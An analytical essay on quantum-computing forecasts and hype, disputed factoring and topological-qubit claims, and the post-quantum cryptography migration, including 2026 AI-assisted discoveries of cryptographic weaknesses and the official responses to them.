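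A road map can also be accurate and still mislead. In 2020 IBM promised a chip with more than 1,000 qubits by 2023, and it delivered that chip, Condor, on time. But IBM built its next systems around a much smaller chip with lower error rates, because the number of qubits was no longer the main obstacle.

Vague claims spread more easily than precise ones. *Making Sense of Quantum Technology* (Löffler, van Veenen and colleagues, 2026) describes how scientists use broad predictions such as "faster computation" to interest more people, since a specific use appeals only to those who need it. Its interviews are mildly reassuring, however, because most of the 12 policymakers, funders, journalists and other non-experts interviewed had a nuanced view of the technology.

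Researchers disagree about whether they are responsible for how others use their papers. In a discussion published as *Future of Quantum Computing* (2025), Aaronson said that companies had gone public, or pitched to investors, on claims about uses such as quantum image recognition, sometimes citing published papers as support. He thinks authors should anticipate such misreadings. The physicist Edward Farhi replied that he cares only whether his papers are correct and of high quality. If most researchers agree with Farhi, forecasters can't assume that a correct paper supports the claims others cite it for.

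### What a qubit count leaves out

The estimate that just under a million physical qubits could break RSA-2048 assumes a chip on which every component works, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. No factory makes such chips reliably. *Automated Compilation Including Dropouts* (2025) warns that discarding every imperfect chip might be too expensive to be viable. If 1% of qubits failed at random, a block of 1,000 qubits, roughly what one logical qubit needs, would be flawless about once in 23,000 attempts.

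Engineers can work around dead qubits and connections. The best earlier method often keeps the full code distance despite several of them, but it doubles the number of steps in each round of error checking. The new method in the same paper needs either no extra steps or 50% more. Anker and Debroy (2025), in *Optimized Measurement Schedules for the Surface Code with Dropout*, simulated chips with missing components and improved on the original method by 14.5% when 1% were missing and 23.6% when 3% were missing.

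These results suggest that defects make the attack slower and increase the number of qubits it needs somewhat, but don't rule it out. If every round took twice as long, a run of just under a week would take just under two weeks. A real chip would need more than the estimated million qubits, but probably not ten times as many.

Other assumptions can change the count by more. A cat qubit is a superconducting qubit designed to make one of the two basic kinds of error very rare, so it needs less error correction. The full title of *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) gives 22,593 as the number of cat qubits needed to break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days. An evaluation in the paper's appendix, for a stated code distance and error rates, gives 49,649. A news story will usually repeat the number in the title.

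### Factoring with a dog

In *Replication of Quantum Factorisation Records with an 8-bit Home Computer*, Gutmann and Neuhaus (2025) set out to match every quantum factoring record using a 1981 VIC-20, an abacus and a dog. The paper is a joke, but its serious purpose is to show how experimenters pick numbers that are easy to factor.

One trick is to choose two factors that are very close together. The factors of 143, 11 and 13, are 2 apart, so adding 1 gives a perfect square, 144, whose root, 12, is midway between them. If the factors are 6 apart, as with 17 × 23 = 391, adding 9 gives a perfect square, 400. In 2024 researchers announced that they had factored 2,048-bit numbers on a machine from the company D-Wave. The ten numbers in their paper all had factors either 2 or 6 apart, so the only unknown was which of the two gaps applied. The VIC-20 program factored each in about 16.5 seconds.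 Real RSA keys never have factors this close, because the rules for generating them require the two primes to be far apart.

A second trick is to do most of the computation on an ordinary computer. In 2019, one team factored 1,099,551,473,989 with a three-qubit circuit, after ordinary processing had made the task much simpler. A third is to use the answer in designing the experiment. The demonstrations that factored 15 in 2001 and 21 in 2012 did this, which cut the qubits needed from 8 and 10 respectively to 2. An earlier parody used the same shortcut to "factor" a 20,000-digit number with two qubits.

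The dog, Scribble, barked three times, and three is a factor of both 15 and 21. Gutmann and Neuhaus propose a stricter test. A third party would multiply two random primes of 64 or 128 bits, discard the primes and give the experimenters the product. The experimenters would have to factor ten such products without first converting the problem into an easier one.

The criticism of quantum factoring records is correct, and Gidney, whose estimate of what it would take to break RSA-2048 is now the standard one, has mocked the records too. But we can infer little about future machines from this criticism, because factoring is still a poor measure of progress. The proposed test would expose a false claim, though it would come too late to trigger action.

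Easy demonstrations reach the people who plan defences. In May 2025 The Quantum Insider's *Thales Data Threat Report Warns That Q-Day Looms* described an attack on a 50-bit RSA key by a 5,000-qubit computer as a sign of "real-world progress". That computer was an annealer, a special-purpose device that searches for low-energy arrangements and can't run Shor's algorithm. An ordinary laptop can factor a 50-bit number in roughly a second by trying every possible divisor, of which there are at most about 33 million.

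### Microsoft's topological qubits

In February 2025 Microsoft announced Majorana 1, calling it the first chip built on topological qubits, and said practical quantum computing was "years, not decades" away. Most qubits lose their information when something disturbs them at a single point. A topological qubit would spread the information across the separated ends of tiny wires, so no local disturbance could corrupt it. This works only if the wires are in a particular superconducting state, with an energy gap that protects the information.

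Microsoft checked for that state with its own test, the topological gap protocol. Legg (2025) argued in *Comment on "InAs-Al hybrid devices passing the topological gap protocol"* that the test has no consistent definition of "gap" or "topological" and uses different settings for simulated and experimental data. He also showed that the same data could give different results depending on the range of magnetic fields or voltages included, according to Science News' *Physicists are mostly unconvinced by Microsoft's new topological quantum chip*. Caltech theorist Jason Alicea told the American Physical Society that the threshold for claiming such a discovery should be much higher.

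In June 2026, 16 months after publishing Microsoft's paper, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed critique by Legg. *Critique published by Nature challenges Microsoft's quantum computing claims* (2026), an announcement from his employer, the University of St Andrews, blames coding errors and a flawed tuning procedure, and says that data Microsoft had not presented seemed to contradict its claim. Microsoft rejects the criticism. Chetan Nayak, who leads its hardware work, told ChannelNews that the company stands by its research and that chips now carrying out quantum operations were set up with the disputed software. *Nature* had already retracted two earlier papers that Microsoft backed.

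The original claim had meanwhile reached advice for businesses. An IBM presentation on quantum-safe products (2025) puts the unveiling of Majorana 1 on a timeline that leads to a codebreaking computer. KPMG's *Q-Day* (2026), published at least nine months after Legg made his objections public, calls the chip a "significant milestone" and mentions that some experts are sceptical. Two documents are too few to show how common this is, but they illustrate how it happens. A launch is easy to put on a timeline, while a dispute about test settings is hard to summarise and has no obvious date.

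Forecasters don't need to settle the physics. They should give the claim almost no weight until an independent group confirms that the qubits are topological. This hardly changes the forecasts, because the earliest credible dates for codebreaking depend on neutral-atom and superconducting machines.

### When the forecaster sells the defence

Companies also profit from fear of quantum computers. The best-known expert survey, by Mosca and Piani, is a joint product of the Global Risk Institute and evolutionQ, where Mosca is co-founder and chief executive. On its page, the institute openly describes evolutionQ as a leading provider of quantum-safe cybersecurity.

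That commercial interest could affect the choice of respondents, the questions and the order in which the results appear. The 2024 summary by Mosca and Piani, for example, gives the higher ten-year figure, 34%, before the lower one, 19%. The interest seems much less likely to change the answers of respondents such as Peter Shor, who have their own reputations to protect. The survey also publishes both figures and the range of opinion behind them, and it reported lower figures in 2022 and 2023, when higher ones would have been better for business.

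Comparing the survey with an outside estimate is more useful than speculating about motives. Ivezic reports that Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, which has no product to sell, estimated that a codebreaking machine could arrive within 15 years, or possibly ten with better error-correcting codes. The survey's 51–70% chance of one within 15 years is broadly consistent with that. The conflict of interest therefore justifies checking the numbers but not discarding them. It gives more reason to doubt the accompanying advice to act immediately, which a reader should accept only on separate grounds, such as how long migration takes.

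Other vendor material deserves less trust. evolutionQ's *Quantum Briefing Note* treats announcements by Google, Microsoft, IBM and IonQ in spring 2025 as evidence that the threat may be accelerating, although announcements are what hype affects most. A survey for the security company Entrust (2026) found that 51% of respondents expected a codebreaking machine in as little as five years. The 51% is a share of people who work with IT security, whereas the 5–14% in the 2024 expert survey is an average probability given by specialists. A reader who compared the two numbers directly could easily conclude that the danger had grown tenfold.

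### Jensen Huang's twenty years

Dismissals can mislead forecasters as badly as hype does. In January 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told analysts that 15 years would be early for "very useful" quantum computers, 30 would be late, and many people would believe 20. *Quantum computing stocks take a hit* (Cyprus Mail, 2025) reported that shares in Rigetti, D-Wave, Quantum Computing and IonQ all fell by more than 35%, wiping out over $5 billion. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jen-Hsun Huang's simple reminder* later reported falls of more than 40% and a loss of more than $8 billion.

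Huang reasoned that the machines had too few qubits by a factor of between 100,000 and a million. For codebreaking he was right at the time, since the standard estimate of the number of qubits needed was about 190,000 times the number on Google's newest chip. Closing the gap in 20 years would mean doubling the number of qubits every 12 to 14 months, so he wasn't assuming slow progress in hardware. His mistake was to treat the number of qubits needed as fixed. Four months later, Gidney's new estimate made the gap 22 times smaller.

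At an Nvidia event for the quantum industry in March 2025, Huang said he had been surprised to learn that quantum companies were publicly traded. Fortune's *Nvidia CEO says he was surprised that publicly held quantum firms exist* (2025) quotes him asking, "How can a quantum company be public?" By June he said that quantum computing was reaching an inflection point and could help solve some interesting problems in the coming years. This may not be a reversal, because a machine that solves some interesting problems could arrive long before a "very useful" one, and he had defined neither.

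His incentives were mixed as well. Nvidia sells the conventional chips that quantum computers would partly replace, but NBC Chicago's *Quantum stocks like Rigetti plunge* reported that in the January remarks he also predicted the company would play a "very significant part" in building them. The clearer lesson is that share prices would make a terrible trigger. Investors cut the value of four companies by more than a third after a rough estimate that contained no new measurement, so they can't have had a firm view of the date beforehand.

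Sceptics' claims also become less accurate as people repeat them. In *Cheating on Quantum Computing Benchmarks*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) summarised Gutmann and Neuhaus's paper about the dog and said that the largest number a quantum computer had legitimately factored was 35. In the paper, Gutmann and Neuhaus write that the attempt to factor 35 failed.

### Three machines that did not arrive

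Earlier promises of new kinds of computer give some idea of how such claims go wrong.

| Project | Promise | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's Josephson-junction computer | A very fast mainframe made of superconducting switches, cooled close to absolute zero | 1980s | IBM ended the main project in 1983 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project | Parallel machines that reason logically and converse in ordinary language | 1992 | Fast prototypes, but almost no commercial use |
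| HP's The Machine | A computer built around memristor memory | Before 2020 | A 2017 prototype with 160 terabytes of conventional memory |

IBM had trouble with its superconducting memory chips, and silicon was improving so quickly that a delay would have erased most of the expected advantage. The Japanese project, begun in 1982, built working machines that performed logical inferences at impressive speed, but by the time it finished, cheap general-purpose workstations had overtaken specialised ones. In 2010 HP talked of selling memristor memory within about three years, but it later designed its prototype around ordinary memory chips.

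In each case the promoters compared a future machine with the silicon of their own day. The same error is possible for photonic and thermodynamic chips, and for quantum chemistry, where ordinary computers have already caught up on one famous molecule. This error matters less for codebreaking, because Shor's algorithm is so much faster than the known ordinary methods that better silicon can't close the gap.

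These three projects are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show what share of new hardware fails. The Fifth Generation does illustrate the risk of reacting to an announcement. Britain's Alvey programme and the US Strategic Computing Initiative both started in 1983, largely in response to Japan's plans and long before anyone could judge the results.

### Critics of speculation

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected on principle to this way of reacting. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) describes arguments that start with a mere possibility, then drop the "if" and end with a consequence that needs attention now. For example, if molecular manufacturing becomes possible within 20 to 50 years, then society must prepare for an age of abundance. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, which people waste on incredible futures instead of examining present technologies.

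Schiffer's argument about quantum chemistry fits this description quite well, because Schiffer calls for work to start now, whatever the timeline. Nordmann would ask what evidence there is that the large machine will probably be built, and whether it would do what Schiffer fears.

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science and technology studies at Virginia Tech, adds that critics can spread hype too, by accepting promoters' claims about a technology and predicting terrible results instead of wonderful ones. He calls this "criti-hype", a term that Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies to warnings about AI. Neil Selwyn's *Start Where the Pain Is*, published in Critical Studies of Education & Technology, summarises Vinsel's complaint that researchers chase "barely existing" technologies because these bring citations, book contracts and grants. Vinsel wants them to start from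 people's actual suffering and then look for the technology involved. A safety organisation that published a warning about Majorana 1 in 2025 would have helped to advertise a disputed claim.

Both critics are right about the incentives, but neither offers a reliable way to tell which futures to ignore. Nordmann's examples show the difficulty. Brain implants then let paralysed patients spell about five letters a minute, and he mocked the extrapolation that they would match natural speech by 2020. The date was wrong, but in 2023 a team at Stanford decoded a patient's attempted speech at 62 words a minute, a little under half the speed of conversation. Nick Bostrom had argued that people should consider the possibility of human-level AI within 50 years, which Nordmann also treated as incredible. Nineteen years later, AI models have found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet,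 and Bostrom's advice looks much better than Nordmann's.

Vinsel's method of starting from present suffering also misses harms that have not happened yet. Nobody has yet lost a secret to a quantum computer, so under this method NIST would have had no reason to begin work on new encryption in 2016. The philosopher Grunwald takes a middle view that suits safety organisations better. He accepts speculation about future technology, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on.

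### Checking a claim

A watcher can apply that standard by first asking for the assumptions, which for a resource estimate include the error rate, the connections between qubits, the share of dead components and the running time. A watcher can also ask what the researchers have withheld. Arqit's *Two clocks* notes that the neutral-atom estimate of about 10,000 qubits came from a company that had raised $300 million on its thesis and kept back key details, and advises treating the estimate as directional. This advice is more believable because Arqit sells quantum-safe encryption and has a commercial interest in readers taking the alarming number literally.

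The watcher should next go through the source's old claims, recording each promise with its date and exact measure and later marking it as met, late or abandoned. IBM's promise of 1,000 qubits would count as met, and HP's promise of memristor memory as abandoned. The watcher should also note whether the measure turned out to matter, because otherwise IBM's success will look more important than it was.

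Finally, people with no stake in a technology deserve more weight, though few experts fit that description. Amazon's quantum chiefs called Microsoft's approach hype in internal messages, according to The Quantum Insider's *Major Debate Continues to Swirl Around Majorana Findings* (2025), but they work for a competitor. Better sources are government agencies with nothing to sell and experts who admit something inconvenient to their own case. Gidney works at Google and builds the case for quantum codebreaking, yet he volunteered that current error rates could still be masking unknown errors.

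## What planning for post-quantum cryptography achieved

Cryptographers and governments began replacing vulnerable encryption without knowing when, or even whether, a quantum computer would break it. They had the same uncertain forecasts as everyone else, and spent far more than scanning or contingency planning would have cost. The replacement standards were ready when a serious danger appeared in late 2026, although it came from AI rather than a quantum computer.

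### From Shor's algorithm to the first standards

When Shor's work first appeared in 1994, companies were just starting to do business over the internet. RSA was the only public-key method available to them, according to Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026).

Some of the mathematics for a replacement already existed. In 1978 Robert McEliece proposed encryption based on error-correcting codes, and a year later Ralph Merkle described signatures built from hash functions, which reduce any data to a short fingerprint. Both methods needed inconveniently large keys or signatures, so hardly anyone used them. In the 1990s cryptographers turned to lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In 2005 Oded Regev introduced the learning with errors problem, the basis of today's most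 important post-quantum standards.

Learning with errors starts from ordinary linear equations. The private key is a list of numbers *s*. The public key contains a table of random numbers *A* and the list

*b* = *As* + *e*

where *e* is a list of small random errors, and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number, like hours on a clock. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* with school algebra. With them, every known method takes impractically long once *s* contains several hundred numbers.

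Researchers held their first international workshop on post-quantum cryptography in 2006, when the field was still small and academic. A year earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had urged organisations to move from RSA to elliptic curves, which Shor's algorithm also breaks. In 2015 the agency told partners that had not yet switched to avoid spending much on elliptic curves and to prepare for quantum-resistant methods instead.

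Nobody had yet agreed on what those methods should be, so NIST invited proposals in 2016. Anyone could submit a scheme or attack one. NIST accepted 69 submissions in 2017 and cut them to 26 in 2019 and 15 in 2020. In August 2024 it published three standards. ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures, both rely on lattices. SLH-DSA, also for signatures, relies only on hash functions. In March 2025 NIST selected HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as an alternative to ML-KEM. Another lattice-based signature standard was still unfinished at the end of September 2026, according to Żarski and colleagues.

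### Candidates that broke

Researchers broke several promising candidates using ordinary computers. In February 2022 Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could recover a key for Rainbow, one of the three signature finalists, in about 53 hours. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the lowest security level of SIKE, an encryption candidate, in about an hour on a single processor core. Żarski and colleagues also list the signature scheme GeMSS as broken. At least three of the 15 schemes that reached the third round in 2020 have therefore failed.

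The open competition worked, because researchers found these flaws before NIST had made any of the three a standard. But the failures also show that schemes built on new mathematics can be broken even after more than a decade of study. Rainbow dated from 2005 and the method behind SIKE from 2011. SIKE also had the smallest keys of any encryption candidate, so a government in a hurry might well have chosen it in 2020.

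Google and Cloudflare had tested SIKE on live internet connections in 2019, but only in a hybrid with X25519, a widely used elliptic-curve method. An attacker has to break both methods in a hybrid, so breaking SIKE did not expose the test traffic.

In 2026 researchers began using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic's researchers, working with Claude Mythos Preview, found an attack that weakened HAWK, a signature scheme that had passed two rounds of evaluation in a later NIST competition. HAWK's designers withdrew it on 29 July, one day after Anthropic described the attack.

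### Harvest now, decrypt later

The main reason to replace encryption before a quantum computer exists is that an adversary can record and store encrypted traffic today, then decrypt it once such a machine can recover the keys. Changing the encryption later does not protect traffic the adversary has already recorded.

How much this matters depends on how long the information stays sensitive. Bellovin writes on SMBlog that the NSA wants to protect some secrets for 75 years or more, but that he doesn't worry about someone reading his Amazon purchase history that far in the future.

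Digital signatures carry less of this risk. A signature only has to resist forgery while people rely on it, and somebody who breaks a website's signing key in 2040 can't go back and impersonate the site in 2026. This is probably why governments usually set earlier deadlines for key establishment, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key. Long-lived equipment is an exception. If a satellite checks its software updates with a key that nobody can replace, an attacker who breaks that key could install malicious software for as long as the satellite operates.

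### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, who co-writes the annual expert survey on quantum computing, turned this reasoning into a simple rule. Let *x* be the number of years the data must stay secret, *y* the number of years migration will take, and *z* the number of years until a CRQC exists. An organisation should act now if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose a hospital has to keep records secret for 10 years, needs 8 years to migrate to new encryption, and expects a CRQC in 15 years. The secrecy and migration periods add up to 18 years, which is more than 15, so it should start migrating now. Any records it sends with the old encryption after year 5 will become readable before their 10 years are up. Even if the hospital starts today, it won't finish migrating until year 8, so three years of records will be at risk. It would have had to start three years ago to avoid this.

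A shop whose records matter for only two years has a sum of 10 years and can wait another five years. The NSA's 75-year secrets give a sum of 83 years, longer than any dated forecast discussed earlier. Whether the machine arrives in 2029 or 2052 therefore matters most to organisations between these extremes, such as the hospital.

The rule treats *z* as a known date. Since it isn't known, a better question is how likely a CRQC is within *x* + *y* years, which for the hospital means by the end of 2044. The combined forecast by Gershteyn and Alber, 30% by 2040 and 60% by 2050, implies a chance of roughly 40%. The hospital can multiply that chance by the harm and compare the result with the cost of migrating. The rule leaves out cost, so anyone who relied on it alone could spend millions protecting trivial data.

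Its definition of *z* is also too narrow, because data is at risk once anybody can break the encryption by any means, not only with a CRQC. The inequality was a good guide for organisations before 2026 partly because a quantum computer seemed the most likely way to break the old encryption.

### Why reports give three different deadlines

News reports give 2030, 2031 or 2035 as the deadline for US agencies to finish switching to post-quantum cryptography. The 2035 date comes from a presidential memorandum of May 2022, which set a goal of removing as much of the quantum risk as feasible by then. An order that President Trump signed on 22 June 2026 brought the main deadlines forward (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026, *New Executive Orders and Government Strategy Advance US Quantum Innovation*).

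That order, the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), sets a 2030 date for key establishment and a 2031 date for signatures. Otto describes the change as a move from 2035 to 2030, which leaves out the later date for signatures. The order doesn't contain a 2035 date or mention the 2022 memorandum, although Matishak and Martin (2026) write in *Feds* that it gave agencies until 2035 to finish.

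Other organisations have chosen their own dates, several of which appear in Coker (2026), *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*, and Woollacott (2026), *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. The NCSC is the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

| Who set the deadline | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US president, 2022 | Federal systems | 2035, as a goal |
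| US president, 2026 | Most valuable and sensitive civilian systems | End of 2030 for key establishment, end of 2031 for signatures |
| US defence department | All its systems | Support PQC by the end of 2030, use it by the end of 2031 |
| NSA | New purchases for national security systems | From 1 January 2027 |
| NCSC | High-priority UK systems | 2031 |
| Google, Cloudflare and Microsoft | Their own systems | 2029 |
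| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |

The US dates are ambitious. NIST estimates that a new algorithm takes 10 to 20 years to spread, which would make the 2024 standards universal between 2034 and 2044. The order allows a little over six years for key establishment and seven for signatures, although it covers only the most important systems. It also calls for a rule that would give many government contractors until the end of 2030, which should push their suppliers to switch too.

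### Costs, slow adoption and the critics

In 2024 the White House estimated that moving priority federal systems to post-quantum cryptography would cost about $7.1 billion between 2025 and 2035. The estimate excludes national security systems, and officials described it as highly uncertain. At $150,000 per researcher-year, that sum would pay for about 47,000 researcher-years, so no AI safety organisation could contribute noticeably to the work.

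The estimate also assumed the original schedule. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) warns that a rushed migration will cost far more than a planned one and can take down important systems in the process. He compares it to the Y2K repairs, but without the years of planning and testing. Costs to private companies are even less certain. Żarski and colleagues found market forecasts ranging from $2.8 billion by 2030 to $20.5 billion by 2033, largely because forecasters define the market differently.

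Adoption has been uneven. A few companies control most web browsers and large networks, so they could change key establishment for many people at once. In October 2025 Cloudflare reported that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used post-quantum key agreement.

Signatures are harder to replace. ML-DSA's smallest signature is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve signature, and opening one secure web page usually involves several signatures. The extra data is a nuisance on broadband and a serious problem for a sensor with a slow radio link. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can change key establishment now at little cost, but that authentication and constrained links remain difficult. Some older equipment can't accept updates.

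Critics think much of this spending is premature. Peter Gutmann, who co-wrote the parody about factoring with a dog, called quantum cryptanalysis "bollocks" in the title of a talk, and sees the migration as a distraction from flaws that attackers already exploit. Nolen Johnson made a milder case in CyberScoop in November 2026. He accepted that organisations should plan for post-quantum cryptography, but argued that factories and utilities face far more basic and urgent threats.

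The critics are right that no quantum computer has yet decrypted anything of value, and a hospital with unpatched software and no backups should probably fix those problems before it replaces its encryption. Their argument is much weaker for a government that must keep secrets for decades. Some early steps are useful whether or not quantum computers ever break today's encryption. Woollacott reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to build a clear picture of their data, equipment and suppliers, which he said would bring wider security benefits.

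### The lattice papers of 30 November

In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) describes two weeks of rumours in November 2026 that an AI model had broken widely used encryption, including false claims about RSA. Anthropic then published four papers on lattice cryptography, based on work by unreleased Claude models.

The most prominent result concerned structured lattices. In ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the table *A* follows a repeating pattern, which makes the keys much smaller. The middle version of ML-KEM has a public key of 1,184 bytes, compared with 15,632 bytes for FrodoKEM, an unstructured scheme of similar strength. However, an attacker might find a way to exploit the pattern.

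One of the four papers showed that a quantum computer could do so in theory. The method poses no practical threat because, at the sizes people use, it is far slower than the best earlier attacks, which are already too slow to be practical. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that reviewers estimated it would take at least a 302-digit number of quantum operations. The other three papers supported the security of lattice cryptography, especially the unstructured kind. Anthropic said the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", but still ranked both standards among the strongest public-key methods available.

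The reviewers were the Cryptography Incident Review Group, 21 cryptographers from universities and industry. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the group advised organisations to continue migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources. It also recommended using hybrids, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and standardising methods based on more varied mathematics, even with some loss of efficiency.

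In June, the cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) had already disputed an argument for using ML-KEM without also using elliptic-curve cryptography. The argument was that no known attack exploited the structure well enough to beat general methods at the sizes in use. That is still true after Anthropic's paper, but it is less reassuring now that researchers know how to exploit the structure in principle.

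### The undisclosed weaknesses

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA urged everyone who owns, operates or supplies US national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It cited discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. In a joint statement with two other US bodies, the NSA said the discoveries affected some cryptography now in use but were not an "immediate and widespread threat". The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti called such a warning "quite rare" in Paoletto (2026), *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*.

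Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI separately found these weaknesses, which the companies disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December. The discoveries were distinct from the lattice papers. The flaws have always been present in the underlying mathematics, which NIST's post-quantum standards do not share.

The two companies didn't name the affected methods, so outsiders have tried to infer them from the NSA's advice. The agency told operators to look for several unapproved methods, including the most common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, concluded that those curves are probably broken or significantly weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes his analysis and a post by Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief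 executive, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that RSA was affected too.

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) reports hearing from a reliable source that one of these curves, P-256, was broken. He adds that cryptographers call a method broken if it is weaker than expected, even when nobody can use the flaw against real systems. The NSA's list is weaker evidence than it looks because none of the listed methods had approval for national security systems anyway, as Matishak and Martin point out.

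Official advice on how fast to move also differed. On 3 December NIST (2026) told organisations to speed up their plans "aggressively", starting with high-risk and critical systems. The NCSC also asked for urgent action, but within its existing timelines. Soghoian objects that NIST named no algorithms, so organisations must guess what to replace first. He also cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances. If that secrecy lasts, outside observers will have less warning of the next weakness.

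### What the head start was worth

By December 2026, organisations already had standards, working software and two years of experience with them, so Anthropic and OpenAI could plan to finish their own migration within about seven months. If nobody had begun preparing until then, a competition as long as NIST's would not have produced standards until about 2034.

Even if nobody had developed post-quantum cryptography, organisations might still have had some protection. The NSA suggests 3,072-bit RSA and larger elliptic curves as temporary measures for systems that can't yet move to post-quantum methods. If the weaknesses affect only 256-bit curves, organisations could have switched to these measures. Valsorda thinks they might be fine for a while, but attacks improve and quantum computers may still arrive, so many organisations would have had to migrate twice. The preparation probably spared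 them a second migration and a longer period of risk, rather than preventing an immediate collapse of encryption.

Monitoring alone would not have given enough time to prepare. The attack on HAWK in July was a clear public sign that AI models could find serious flaws in cryptography, and the NSA's warning followed four months later. Four months is enough time to do a 100-hour study, but not to design, test and install new encryption. An organisation facing a threat that develops this quickly mostly has to rely on defences that already exist.

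Under the earlier cost model, a general defence can be worth buying even when each threat seems unlikely. Suppose a defence costs 8 units and prevents a loss of 100. If it works against only one threat, which has a 5% chance of occurring, the expected saving is 5, less than the defence costs. If it also works against a second, independent threat with a 5% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 9.75%, so the expected saving rises to 9.75, more than the defence costs.

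This reasoning is easy to abuse, because almost anything looks worthwhile if it gets credit for helping against enough unnamed threats. Post-quantum cryptography deserves some of that credit, because its schemes always had to resist attacks from ordinary computers as well as quantum ones. Attacks on Rainbow and SIKE ruled them out for failing that requirement years before AI models could find similar flaws.

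### Crypto-agility

Besides the standards, an organisation needs crypto-agility, the ability to replace a cryptographic method without rebuilding the system around it. This requires an inventory of where it uses cryptography, software that can switch methods through an update, and equipment that can accept new signing keys. The US order calls for guidance on a "cryptographic bill of materials", which would list the methods inside each product so that software could check them automatically.

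Agility is valuable because it doesn't depend on knowing which method will fail. It would have helped both an organisation that had adopted HAWK and one that relied on a weakened elliptic curve. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) writes that cryptography "is designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". In practice, many systems lack this design, and those systems take decades to migrate.

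Some of the strongest support for crypto-agility comes from people whose companies sell related products. Chris Hickman, who called it the priority in Otto's report on the NSA advisory, works for Keyfactor, which sells tools for managing digital certificates. Goldwasser (2026), *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, urges preparation and agility. Shafi Goldwasser is a Turing Award winner who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. But CIRG gave the same advice, and the failures of Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK support it whether or not anyone profits from it.

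Agility has its own risks, because a system that can use several methods may let an attacker steer it towards the weakest. In 2015 researchers showed that they could force some secure web connections to use deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s, which servers still accepted for compatibility. An agile system therefore has to remove old methods as well as add new ones.

Hybrids reduce the harm from choosing a weak method while an organisation makes the change. In December the NSA allowed a hybrid of ML-KEM and X25519, despite its earlier advice against such combinations, because companies already use it widely. If Valsorda is right, X25519 is one of the weakened methods, but the hybrid is still at least as strong as ML-KEM. But the hybrid that Google and Cloudflare tested in 2019 combined X25519 with SIKE, which failed in 2022. X25519 may now be failing too, so anyone who recorded that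 traffic might eventually be able to read it.

### How much was luck?

The most fortunate part was that AI found serious weaknesses in the old mathematics and not in the new. The NSA's advice at first surprised Schneier, who expected newer methods to be more vulnerable to AI because they have been studied less. The record supports his expectation, since at least three of the 15 third-round candidates failed and HAWK later failed too. If AI had instead found a practical attack on structured lattices, organisations that had moved to ML-KEM without a hybrid would have been worse off for preparing.

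NIST had partly prepared for a failure of lattice-based cryptography. It chose a signature standard based only on hash functions, and picked HQC because it uses different mathematics from ML-KEM. But HQC was not yet a finished standard at the end of September 2026, so a sudden failure would have left NIST without a finished post-quantum standard to replace ML-KEM.

The timing was also lucky. If AI models had become this good at cryptography in 2022, no finished post-quantum standards would have existed. In July 2026, before the undisclosed weaknesses became public, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis". He reasoned that the world was already changing its public-key methods, so new attacks could still influence which ones it adopted (quoted in Willison, 2026).

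The new standards replace RSA and elliptic curves, so they protect against any method of solving the mathematical problems behind those systems, whether it runs on a quantum computer or an ordinary one. The defence covered the new threat from ordinary computers mostly because of careful design, though luck explains much of why it was ready in time.

The forecasters deserve little credit for the result. A critic who said in 2016 that no quantum computer would break real encryption within ten years was right, but if governments had therefore waited, they would have had no replacement ready in 2026. Someone who predicted a codebreaking quantum computer by 2025 would have given useful advice despite being wrong.

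A single success also can't show how often such preparation helps. Suppose one person thinks defences built for one speculative threat turn out to help against another half the time, and a second person thinks this happens 10% of the time. A success in a randomly chosen case would favour the first person's estimate by a factor of five. But this case attracted attention because it succeeded, so it is much weaker evidence.

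In 2005 the NSA also tried to get organisations to adopt better cryptography early, by advising them to move from RSA to elliptic curves. If the weaknesses affect 256-bit curves but not RSA, organisations that moved to those curves got smaller keys and faster encryption for a time but ended up with the weaker method, and some that ignored the advice were safer. Capable people made both efforts for good reasons, but the post-quantum effort had an open competition, several kinds of mathematics and a requirement to resist ordinary attacks. Anyone planning a defence against uncertain threats can copy those features without predicting which threat will become real.

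## Whether a hardware shift would change AI safety work

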